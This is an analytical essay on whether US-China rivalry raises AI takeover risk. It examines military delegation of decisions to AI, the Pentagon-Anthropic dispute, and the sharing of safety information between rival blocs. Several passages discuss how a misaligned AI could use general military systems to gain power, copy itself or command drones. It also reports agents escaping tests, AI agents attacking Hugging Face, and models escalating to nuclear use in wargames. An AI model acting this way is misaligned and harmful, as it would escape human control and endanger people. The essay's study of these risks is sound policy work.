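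The most convincing evidence would come after a crisis unrelated to AI, in a month with no important model release. Researchers could use Hill and Stein's approach to compare strategic models, which matter for military or cyber power, with models from the same laboratories that mainly serve consumers. Suppose that testing fell from 20 days to 14 for the strategic models after the crisis, and from 20 to 18 for the consumer models. Commercial competition could explain the two days lost by both groups, but could not easily explain the additional four days lost by the strategic models. If testing of the strategic models instead grew to 25 days while testing of the consumer models stayed the same, rivalry would be making testing longer, probably because governments had begun to watch the strategic models more closely.

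## The pace at which militaries hand decisions to AI

Rivalry could also raise the risk of takeover after a model has passed its tests, if frightened governments let the model make decisions that officers used to make. But armed forces have other reasons to delegate, and many of the systems they use are too limited to help an AI take over.

### A scale of delegation

A military can delegate a task to AI at four levels:

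- Advice: the AI makes a suggestion, and a person decides and acts.
- Approval: the AI prepares an action but can't carry it out until a person agrees.
- Veto: the AI acts unless a person stops it.
- No review: the AI acts, and nobody has a real chance to stop it.

Military writers often say a human is "in the loop" when the human must approve the AI's decision, and "on the loop" when the human can veto it. The same army may use AI only for advice on one task and let it act without review on another, so a single score for the whole army would be misleading. The examples below are hypothetical.

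| Area | Advice | Approval | Veto | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Summarises intercepted messages | Proposes where to point a satellite, and an analyst agrees | Redirects the satellite unless an analyst objects | Decides what to watch and which reports reach commanders |
| Planning | Compares possible plans | Drafts orders for a commander to sign | Sends orders after a pause in which the commander can cancel them | Issues and revises orders |
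| Targeting | Marks possible targets on a map | Matches a weapon to a target, and an officer authorises the strike | Strikes unless an operator aborts | Chooses and strikes a target after losing contact with its operator |
| Cyber operations | Finds a flaw in enemy software | Writes an attack, and an officer launches it | Attacks while an operator watches | Moves from one network to the next on its own |
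| Nuclear command | Assesses a warning of attack | Prepares a launch that the national leader must order | Launches unless the leader cancels | Launches on its own |

The pace of delegation is how quickly tasks move from advice towards no review. Official labels can hide this movement, because an officer who approves every suggestion within two seconds adds little to a system that needs no approval. A better measure is the average review time:

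$$\text{review time per decision}=\frac{\text{number of reviewers}\times\text{time each spends reviewing}}{\text{number of decisions}}.$$

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. We can infer very little about human control from this number unless we also know how many people reviewed the attacks. One person reviewing them all would have had an average of at most 86 seconds for each, while 100 people working around the clock could have spent almost two and a half hours on each.

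Long reviews can fail too if they rely on wrong data. NOTUS also reports that American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school because reportedly outdated data listed it as a military facility. A reviewer who checked the target against the same data would have approved it.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders have five main sources of evidence:

- Directives and waivers show what officials permit, though units may do less than the rules allow, or more.
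- Procurement terms can show whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its AI or switch it off.
- Review times are the most direct evidence of human control, but armies seldom publish them.
- Fielded systems turn up in videos, wreckage and budgets.
- Disputes with suppliers sometimes force both sides to explain in court what they want.

Inspecting a weapon may not reveal how much its users delegate to it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander could change that with an order, and the weapon would look the same. Comparing countries is also difficult because governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*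 notes.

Governments keep software settings, most cyber operations and nuclear procedures secret, some much more than others. American courts, congressional auditors and journalists regularly uncover details about the Pentagon, while China discloses far less. Anyone who counted public examples would probably conclude that the United States is handing decisions to AI faster than China, whether or not it is.

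### Drones, jamming and cost

In Ukraine, weapons are gaining autonomy largely because of jamming. Most drones need a constant link to a human operator and may drift off course or crash if jamming cuts it. A drone that can recognise a target and steer itself can finish the attack without the operator.

Autonomy would also save labour. *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that one small attack drone needs three to six people to hit a target, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, so software that replaced even one person per crew would free many soldiers.

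It is unclear how far militaries have gone in handing decisions to AI. CSIS describes target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, but also says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Later in the same report, it claims that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements conflict unless "fully autonomous" systems can do less than that, so the report is poor evidence that either the Russian or the Ukrainian army has widely adopted strikes without human review.

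Rivalry may help explain the use of autonomous drones even when jamming is the immediate reason for it. If rivalry leads to war, and the enemy's jamming then leads a military to use autonomous drones, those drones are part of rivalry's effect. But the United States and China are not at war, and the war in Ukraine provides little evidence of how fast two states hand decisions to AI when they compete without fighting.

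Researchers could better understand why units let drones choose targets by comparing different parts of the front. If units do this only where jamming is heavy, and return to remote control when they receive drones with fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming, lost radio links would explain most of the delegation. If autonomy also spread where radio links worked well, cost, speed or a shortage of soldiers would be more likely causes.

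Cost is important to the Pentagon. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials setting up the command included "winning the cost exchange" in its mission in a memo of 30 November. This means using a cheap drone to destroy something much more expensive, or to make the enemy waste it. Any army would want to do that, even if its enemy had no AI.

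The Pentagon plans to expand autonomous warfare quickly and wants a new command, AUTOWARCOM, to begin operating by 1 October 2027. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million and that its 2027 budget request was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. The Army has orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, missiles, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether Congress will support the command.

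These figures measure spending on unmanned systems, not how many decisions the military delegates to them. The Pentagon could buy a million remotely controlled drones and still have a person approve every strike. The purchasing rules may be a better indicator of delegation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes officials saying that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity. If the exercises reward speed and hits but don't penalise mistakes that a human reviewer would have caught, they will favour systems with less review.

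### American policy in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In June President Trump ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, citing competition as one reason. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". These statements are direct evidence that American officials use rivalry to justify faster adoption, but weaker evidence that rivalry caused the order, because the White House also blamed earlier administrations for excessive bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers.

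The order matters for takeover risk mainly because it covers general AI models as well as weapons. Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and to change their purchasing procedures within 120 days. He also required testing and called for systems that people can monitor and correct. Agencies could follow both instructions, but if they start using a model in secret work soon after its release, users elsewhere will have had little time to find its faults.

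Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. If a developer discovered that a model it had already delivered was misaligned, the developer could not switch it off on its own authority. The rule could also reduce the danger, because a misaligned AI that gained control of the developer's computers could not secretly alter the military's copy. The net effect depends on whether the military can detect a fault and shut the model down as quickly as the developer could.

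The order gave the Pentagon until early September to update its main rules on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Commanders must use such weapons with appropriate care and obey the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). A defence official told NOTUS that a human operator had always been in the loop. Even if that is true, the directive allows the military to change this practice.

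CSIS also warns that officials tend to apply the directive to the drone or missile and not to the software that assigns its targets. The Pentagon could therefore delegate much more to planning software without changing the status of any weapon. Updating the directive to cover this software would make such delegation easier to detect. Updating it to shorten the approval process for weapons would be a sign of haste, but showing that rivalry was responsible would require a comparison with less threatened countries.

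A memo on drone defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how officials can put more weight on speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days, and anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. Because refusing now takes more effort, some officials will probably approve systems they would once have questioned. But the memo didn't change the rules for using the defences, and a system that shoots down drones has little other power.

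The Government Accountability Office, which investigates the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that helps staff understand the principles had permission to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February.

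Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The survey also has no earlier, calmer year for comparison. It does show that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI without fully staffing one of the offices meant to keep that use responsible. Whatever the reason, this would make it easier for a misaligned system to go unnoticed.

### The dispute with Anthropic

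In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Fudan University, Anthropic had refused contract terms permitting "any lawful use" of its models and wanted to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. Over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The majority accepted that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks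 that the contract allowed. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the judges didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant.

The dispute shows that the Pentagon wants to decide for itself how it uses AI, but not that it had decided to let AI kill without review. A government might insist on the same terms even without a rival, because armies don't normally let suppliers decide how their equipment is used. Rivalry would be a more convincing explanation if the Pentagon had accepted similar limits from suppliers until a crisis with China and then demanded their removal.

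Other companies now have a reason to drop their own limits. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights Trump's instruction to end agreements with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. A useful indicator would be how many leading developers still forbid using their models in autonomous weapons, and whether that number falls faster in threatened countries.

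A supplier's limits could raise or lower takeover risk. They can keep AI out of dangerous roles, but a military also has a legitimate interest in knowing why its AI might refuse an order, because a refusal could come from the developer's rules or from a goal that nobody intended.

### China and the understandings between leaders

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That motive depends on having an adversary, and it applies to planning as well as weapons. But Chinese officers may still approve each action, even if the military wants to decide faster. The White House has claimed that competitors neglect human oversight, but it published no evidence for this.

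The US and Chinese governments have publicly agreed on one limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point. The Los Angeles Times later described the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the actual wording is much narrower. It would still allow AI to assess a warning of attack or recommend a response, as long as a person decided whether to launch. Such advice could matter a great deal if the warning were false and the leader had only minutes to decide.

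Trump and Xi reached a broader but less certain understanding two years later, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

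VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That fits Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have not explained how they would check compliance or what counts as a major action. If a general orders an attack and 500 drones then choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation but reviewed none of the strikes. An army could therefore delegate almost all its targeting and still claim to keep humans in charge.

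The 2024 statement is modest evidence that rivals can agree to limit delegation where a mistake would be disastrous for both. The 2026 understanding is weaker evidence, because neither side would have to change what it does. The understanding would be much stronger evidence if both governments published the same text and cancelled or redesigned a system to comply with it.

American legislators may create firmer rules. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, which would give Congress a record of failures that it lacks.

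### Experiments on trust and escalation

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among the best informed. A human approver may therefore provide less protection in an army that has only just adopted AI and given its staff basic training. The participants were members of the public, though, and trained officers might behave differently.

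In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams through a fictional US-China crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive and differed significantly on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. Officers who test a plan on simulated colleagues could therefore get a false impression of how real people would react.

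In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The games involved no real forces or victims, so this percentage doesn't predict what the models would do in command. The results are still a good reason to keep models from making such decisions.

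None of these experiments measures whether a threat makes officers delegate more. Researchers could test that by giving officers the same AI system, with a known error rate, and telling a randomly chosen half that an attack is likely. For each of several tasks, officers would choose whether the AI only advises, acts once they approve, acts unless they veto, or acts without review. The researchers should give both groups the same time to decide. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether officers delegated more out of fear of the enemy or for lack of time.

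### Which delegation gives AI power

A drone that chooses its own target can kill the wrong people, but it can't do much to seize control of a country. Its software has a narrow purpose, its battery soon runs out, and it can't copy itself or persuade anyone. Thousands of drones that made the same mistake could cause a massacre without making an AI takeover more likely.

General systems are more dangerous, even when they only give advice. An AI that summarises intelligence for a whole command can influence what every officer believes, and one that drafts plans can learn where the forces are and who controls them. An AI used in cyber operations needs to be able to break into computers, and a misaligned system would need the same ability to copy itself or acquire more computing power. OpenAI's agents already had that ability when they attacked Hugging Face.

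The software that coordinates drones lies between these cases. Ukraine's system, Delta, combines reports from satellites, drones and other sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield, and CSIS expects software of this kind eventually to make decisions from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. A misaligned AI that controlled such software could command thousands of machines. Jamming might limit this danger by pushing armies to make each drone more autonomous, since a drone that needs no instructions is harder for a central AI to redirect, though it is also harder for a person to stop.

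Indicators from planning, intelligence and cyber operations should therefore carry more weight than a count of autonomous drones. Governments also conceal these areas the most, so the public evidence is strongest for the military activities least relevant to takeover.

### Comparing threatened and unthreatened states

To separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of cost and better technology, researchers could compare how quickly a threatened state and a similar state that faces less danger hand decisions to AI. Poland and Spain, for example, both belong to NATO and the European Union and can buy from many of the same suppliers, but Poland borders Ukraine and Russia's Kaliningrad region. The best task to compare would be one that jamming hardly affects, such as supply planning.

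In a hypothetical example, AI makes 10% of military planning decisions in both Poland and Spain, subject only to a human veto. After a new Russian threat, the share rises to 35% in Poland and 20% in Spain. Cheaper or better software could explain the 10-point increase that both countries share. Poland's additional 15 points would suggest that the threat sped up delegation.

Comparing Poland with Spain might underestimate how much a threat to Poland speeds up its delegation of decisions to AI, because Spain could copy its ally or respond to the same threat. Poland would probably also increase its defence budget, but researchers shouldn't subtract the effect of that spending if the threat caused it. They would need to check that the two countries had been delegating at a similar pace before the threat, and that Poland hadn't already planned a new system for that year.

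Even a clear result would be only moderate evidence about takeover. An analyst might put the probability of extra delegation at 0.7 if rivalry raises the overall risk and 0.5 if rivalry lowers it, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The second probability is fairly high because the delay that rivalry causes could outweigh the harm from extra delegation, as with shorter tests. If Poland delegated no faster than Spain, the ratio would be 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

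The result might also differ between tasks. A threatened army could give its drones more freedom because losing one matters little, yet keep officers in charge of planning because a bad plan could lose the war. Kempkey and colleagues think commanders may become more cautious for this reason. An average across all military AI would then show faster delegation even though the systems most useful to a misaligned AI had gained no authority.

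## Whether safety information passes between rival blocs

A laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in its own AI could save a foreign laboratory from the same fault by reporting it. Rivalry discourages such reports, but it also discourages sharing how to build stronger models. Its effect on takeover risk therefore depends on which kind of information countries stop sharing.

### Safety information and capability information

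Safety information helps people find, prevent or contain dangerous behaviour by AI. It includes test methods, failure reports and safeguard designs. It is hard to separate from capability information, which is knowledge of how strong a model is or how its developers built it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. A laboratory that taught a rival this technique would make the rival's models both better behaved and more useful.

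Some tests reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. To check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to write questions about making one, and a rival could learn from those questions. The results would also show how well the model can answer them.

The danger of sharing a failure report depends on the failure. Suppose an agent escapes from a test because an engineer left a password in a file. A rival who reads the report can check for the same mistake but learns almost nothing else. If the agent instead escaped through a software flaw that nobody had noticed, the rival would learn that the model can find such flaws, and might learn how to exploit this one.

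Joint testing is riskier still, because the testers need access to the model. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House science adviser, said that China's Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's model Fable (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). An American developer that believes him is unlikely to want Chinese testers to put thousands of questions to an unreleased model.

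Information about AI capabilities can also make people safer. Banks in both the US and China needed to know that Anthropic's model Mythos could break into computer systems, so that they could repair their software before criminals got a similar tool. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks on this, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

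Lara Thurnherr, who worked on the paper with Bucknall, has separately proposed that the British and American AI safety institutes sort information into three groups: what to share with partner institutes, what to withhold, and what to judge case by case. Her proposal concerns mostly friendly governments. For rivals, the sorting might look like this:

| Information | Benefit for safety | What else it may reveal | Treatment |
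|---|---|---|---|
| How an agent escaped through an engineer's mistake | Others can check for the same mistake | Very little | Share |
| A general method for testing whether agents exceed their instructions | Others can run the test | Which dangers the developer expects | Share |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Others can prepare for similar models | How strong the model is | Case by case |
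| Test questions about biological weapons | Others can test for the same danger | Knowledge about weapons | Withhold |
| Free access to the model | Others may find faults that its developer missed | Enough output to help copy it | Withhold |

### What rivals could safely share

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use. They examined four areas of research and concluded that two of them, verification and shared protocols, may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well.

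Verification means checking that someone has kept an agreement. An inspector might confirm how much computing power a company used without seeing its model. Rivals need such methods because they don't trust each other, and for the same reason neither will accept a method it hasn't examined. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, solved a similar problem. The country below could inspect the aircraft first to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors.

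Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a laboratory takes when an agent escapes. A developer can explain whom it calls and what it switches off without revealing how it trained the agent.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation and left the benefits for later research, so the safest areas to share may not be the ones that would most reduce takeover risk. A reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers could prevent more harm than any protocol. But a developer could also use that method to fix and release a model it would otherwise have held back, and a rival might not want to help with that.

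### A ladder of evidence

This table lists kinds of evidence that rivals share safety information, from very weak at the top to very strong at the bottom. The last column gives a reason to doubt each kind.

| Evidence | Example | How it could occur without useful sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024 | Leaders wanted better relations or a trade deal |
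| Joint statements | Both countries signed the Carolina Principles in 2026 | The text commits nobody to share anything |
| Published methods | A laboratory puts a safety test online | The laboratory published it for customers and other scientists |
| Exchanged test results | Two governments compare what their tests found (hypothetical) | Each side picked results that made it look good |
| Joint testing | American and British institutes ran a testing exercise together | Each side held back its most worrying models |
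| A safeguard adopted because a rival supplied it | A Chinese laboratory installs an American shutdown system (hypothetical) | The laboratory would soon have built its own |

Meetings and statements are weak evidence that rival governments are sharing safety information, because governments have reasons to produce them either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a high-level meeting in a given year is 90% if two governments are exchanging useful safety information and 80% if they aren't, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a real exchange should raise it only to 22% after a meeting. If the chance of joint testing is 30% with a real exchange and 2% without one, the ratio is 15, and seeing joint testing should raise the same person's estimate from 20% to 79%.

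Two governments can also agree on something that does not improve safety. The Carolina Principles, which Chen calls a rare case of the United States and China agreeing on technology, discourage AI-specific rules.

Published methods are weak evidence of cooperation, but they may account for most of the safety information that reaches a rival. A Chinese engineer who finds an American safety test online can use it without permission from either government. Two useful indicators are whether laboratories publish fewer safety methods as rivalry grows, and whether they cut back on capability papers faster. If they do cut capability papers faster, secrecy might delay dangerous AI by more than it weakens precautions. Secrecy about capability can also make a close race less intense, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

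### The nuclear locks

Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. During the Berlin and Cuban crises of those years, the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at almost any other time.

The Americans could do this because both governments saw that they would benefit from preventing accidental escalation. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

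The case shows that bitter enemies sometimes share safeguards, but it's much weaker evidence that rivalry makes the world safer. A government can receive a design and never use it, so the locks count as the strongest kind of evidence only if the Soviet Union installed some because of American help. The two countries also needed the locks largely because their rivalry had led them to build so many nuclear weapons.

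Rivals have much the same shared interest in AI safety. A misaligned system that escaped from an American laboratory could do great damage in China, and vice versa, so each country would benefit if the other's laboratories had better safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably make an AI less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval, as long as the techniques reveal nothing sensitive.

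Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to sharing AI safety methods than it was to sharing nuclear locks, because training a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The closest equivalent to a nuclear lock would be something separate from the model, such as a switch that cuts a data centre off from the internet. A government could probably share plans for the switch, but it would be much more reluctant to explain how its best laboratory trains a model to be honest.

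### What the United States and China have exchanged

The United States and China have met several times about AI and agreed on some general statements, but there is no public sign that either government has given the other a test result or a safeguard.

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi approved their governments' first talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May, where the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

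Suspicion wasn't the only problem at the Geneva talks. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Diplomats can't easily compare test methods they have never used, so the talks might have achieved little even between friendlier countries. The two governments also seemed to want different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as part of steadying the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

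Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these discussions modest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the two presidents' nuclear statement of November 2024 as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the new round of talks in 2026. The Geneva channel ended because the American government changed, not because of a quarrel with China, which makes its loss harder to blame on rivalry. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue it, but they didn't seem interested.

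#### From Mythos to Shenzhen

Alarm about Mythos brought the American and Chinese governments back to the subject in spring 2026. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers still gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. In May, Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to start talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

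Before that meeting, according to Chen, American officials floated the idea of asking laboratories in both countries to share safety information that could prevent cyberattacks involving AI. They also planned to complain about distillation at the same talks, so they would have been accusing some companies of theft while asking them all to trust each other.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,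 2026) reports that the White House described the agreement in almost the same way, but used Trump's preferred name for AI. Officials could exchange views without sharing safety information, for example by reading out prepared speeches, so the agreement is better evidence that the two countries are willing to meet than that they will share such information.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the United States, was more specific on 10 November. He spoke of exchanging "best practices" for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would clearly pass safety information between rivals, but Bessent was describing a hope. Chen reports that in early September the United States had not published the criteria for its own voluntary reviews of new models. If that was still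 true in November, American officials would have had to show Beijing something they hadn't shown their own public.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Besides the understanding about military decisions that Bessent described, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiators would write them.

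Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A participant list that included people who test models would be a better sign than another warm statement, and an agreed test that both countries' laboratories then used would be better still.

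### Safety institutes and joint research

Countries can also cooperate without involving their leaders, through AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. Bucknall and colleagues mention a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 without China, so the closest official exchange has taken place among friendly countries.

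We'd expect this if rivalry blocks sharing. But Britain and the United States also have a common language and a long history of sharing intelligence, so they would probably work more closely with each other than with China even if rivalry were mild. Rivalry might also encourage exchange inside a bloc, as allies pool their testing to keep up with a common opponent. Any country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could pass test methods between them, which a count of direct American–Chinese exchanges would miss.

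Safety information can also pass through unofficial talks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, helps chair one such dialogue and has sounded out Chinese contacts about American proposals, according to Chen. People in these meetings can speak more freely than ministers, but the meetings leave few records to count.

Scientists leave better records because they publish together. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as American researchers' main foreign partner on AI safety papers and has kept that position, though Americans still write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. Their chart counts a paper once for each foreign country among its authors, so the counts can add up to more than the number of papers.

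These figures show that rivalry between governments hasn't stopped scientists from working together. They are weak evidence about the effect of the most intense rivalry, because the chart leaves out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, and the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips only in October 2022.

Newer data would be most useful for comparing co-authorship with rivals to co-authorship with allies. In an invented example, Chinese co-authors appear on 10% of American safety papers before a crisis and 6% after it, while British co-authors fall from 8% to 7%. Something that affects all foreign partners, such as a cut in travel budgets, could explain a fall of one percentage point. The other three points would suggest an effect of rivalry. If joint American-Chinese papers in astronomy fell just as sharply, the reason might be stricter visas, which could still be an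 effect of rivalry but not of secrecy about AI.

Joint research also spreads capability. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning. With less rivalry, there would probably be more such laboratories, and they might bring dangerous AI sooner.

### Whether rivalry blocks sharing or creates it

The same talks can be read in two opposite ways. One reading is that rivalry blocks the exchange of safety information. Chinese officials suspected a trap in Geneva, American officials suspect theft, and more than two years of occasional talks have produced no known exchange of test results. Bucknall and colleagues also find much less cooperation between the two governments than between their scientists and companies, as we'd expect if the most security-minded people are the least willing to share.

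On the other reading, rival governments exchange safety information because they fear each other's accidents. The governments had let their dialogue lapse and resumed it when Mythos alarmed them both. The September talks followed the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials, who had dismissed runaway AI in 2024, stressed the importance of the new talks, and China's internet regulator warned publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that both sides wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed their borders.

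The second reading explains the timing better, but it doesn't show that rivalry helps, because people fear accidents in friendly countries too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that laboratories in the two blocs would tell each other about 60 of every 100 serious failures if relations were good. Rivalry cuts this to 10, and then fear of a disaster raises it to 20. Fear has doubled the sharing, but the laboratories still share 40 fewer failures per 100 than they would if relations were good. To show that rivalry increases sharing overall, someone would have to find safety information that rivals would share but friends wouldn't. Nuclear locks are the closest example, but only because friends have less reason to worry about each other's bombs.

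There are at least two other possible explanations for the timing. Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve discussions. Trade may also have contributed, since officials began the talks during trade negotiations and Beijing saw them as a major result to announce at the summit.

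These explanations predict different things. If fear drives the talks, they should become more frequent and more technical after a serious accident, even during a trade dispute. If American confidence drives them, Washington should lose interest when a Chinese model catches up with American ones. If trade drives them, they should stop when the tariff truce breaks down, regardless of what has happened in AI labs. If rivalry blocks sharing, officials may meet for years without sharing any test results.

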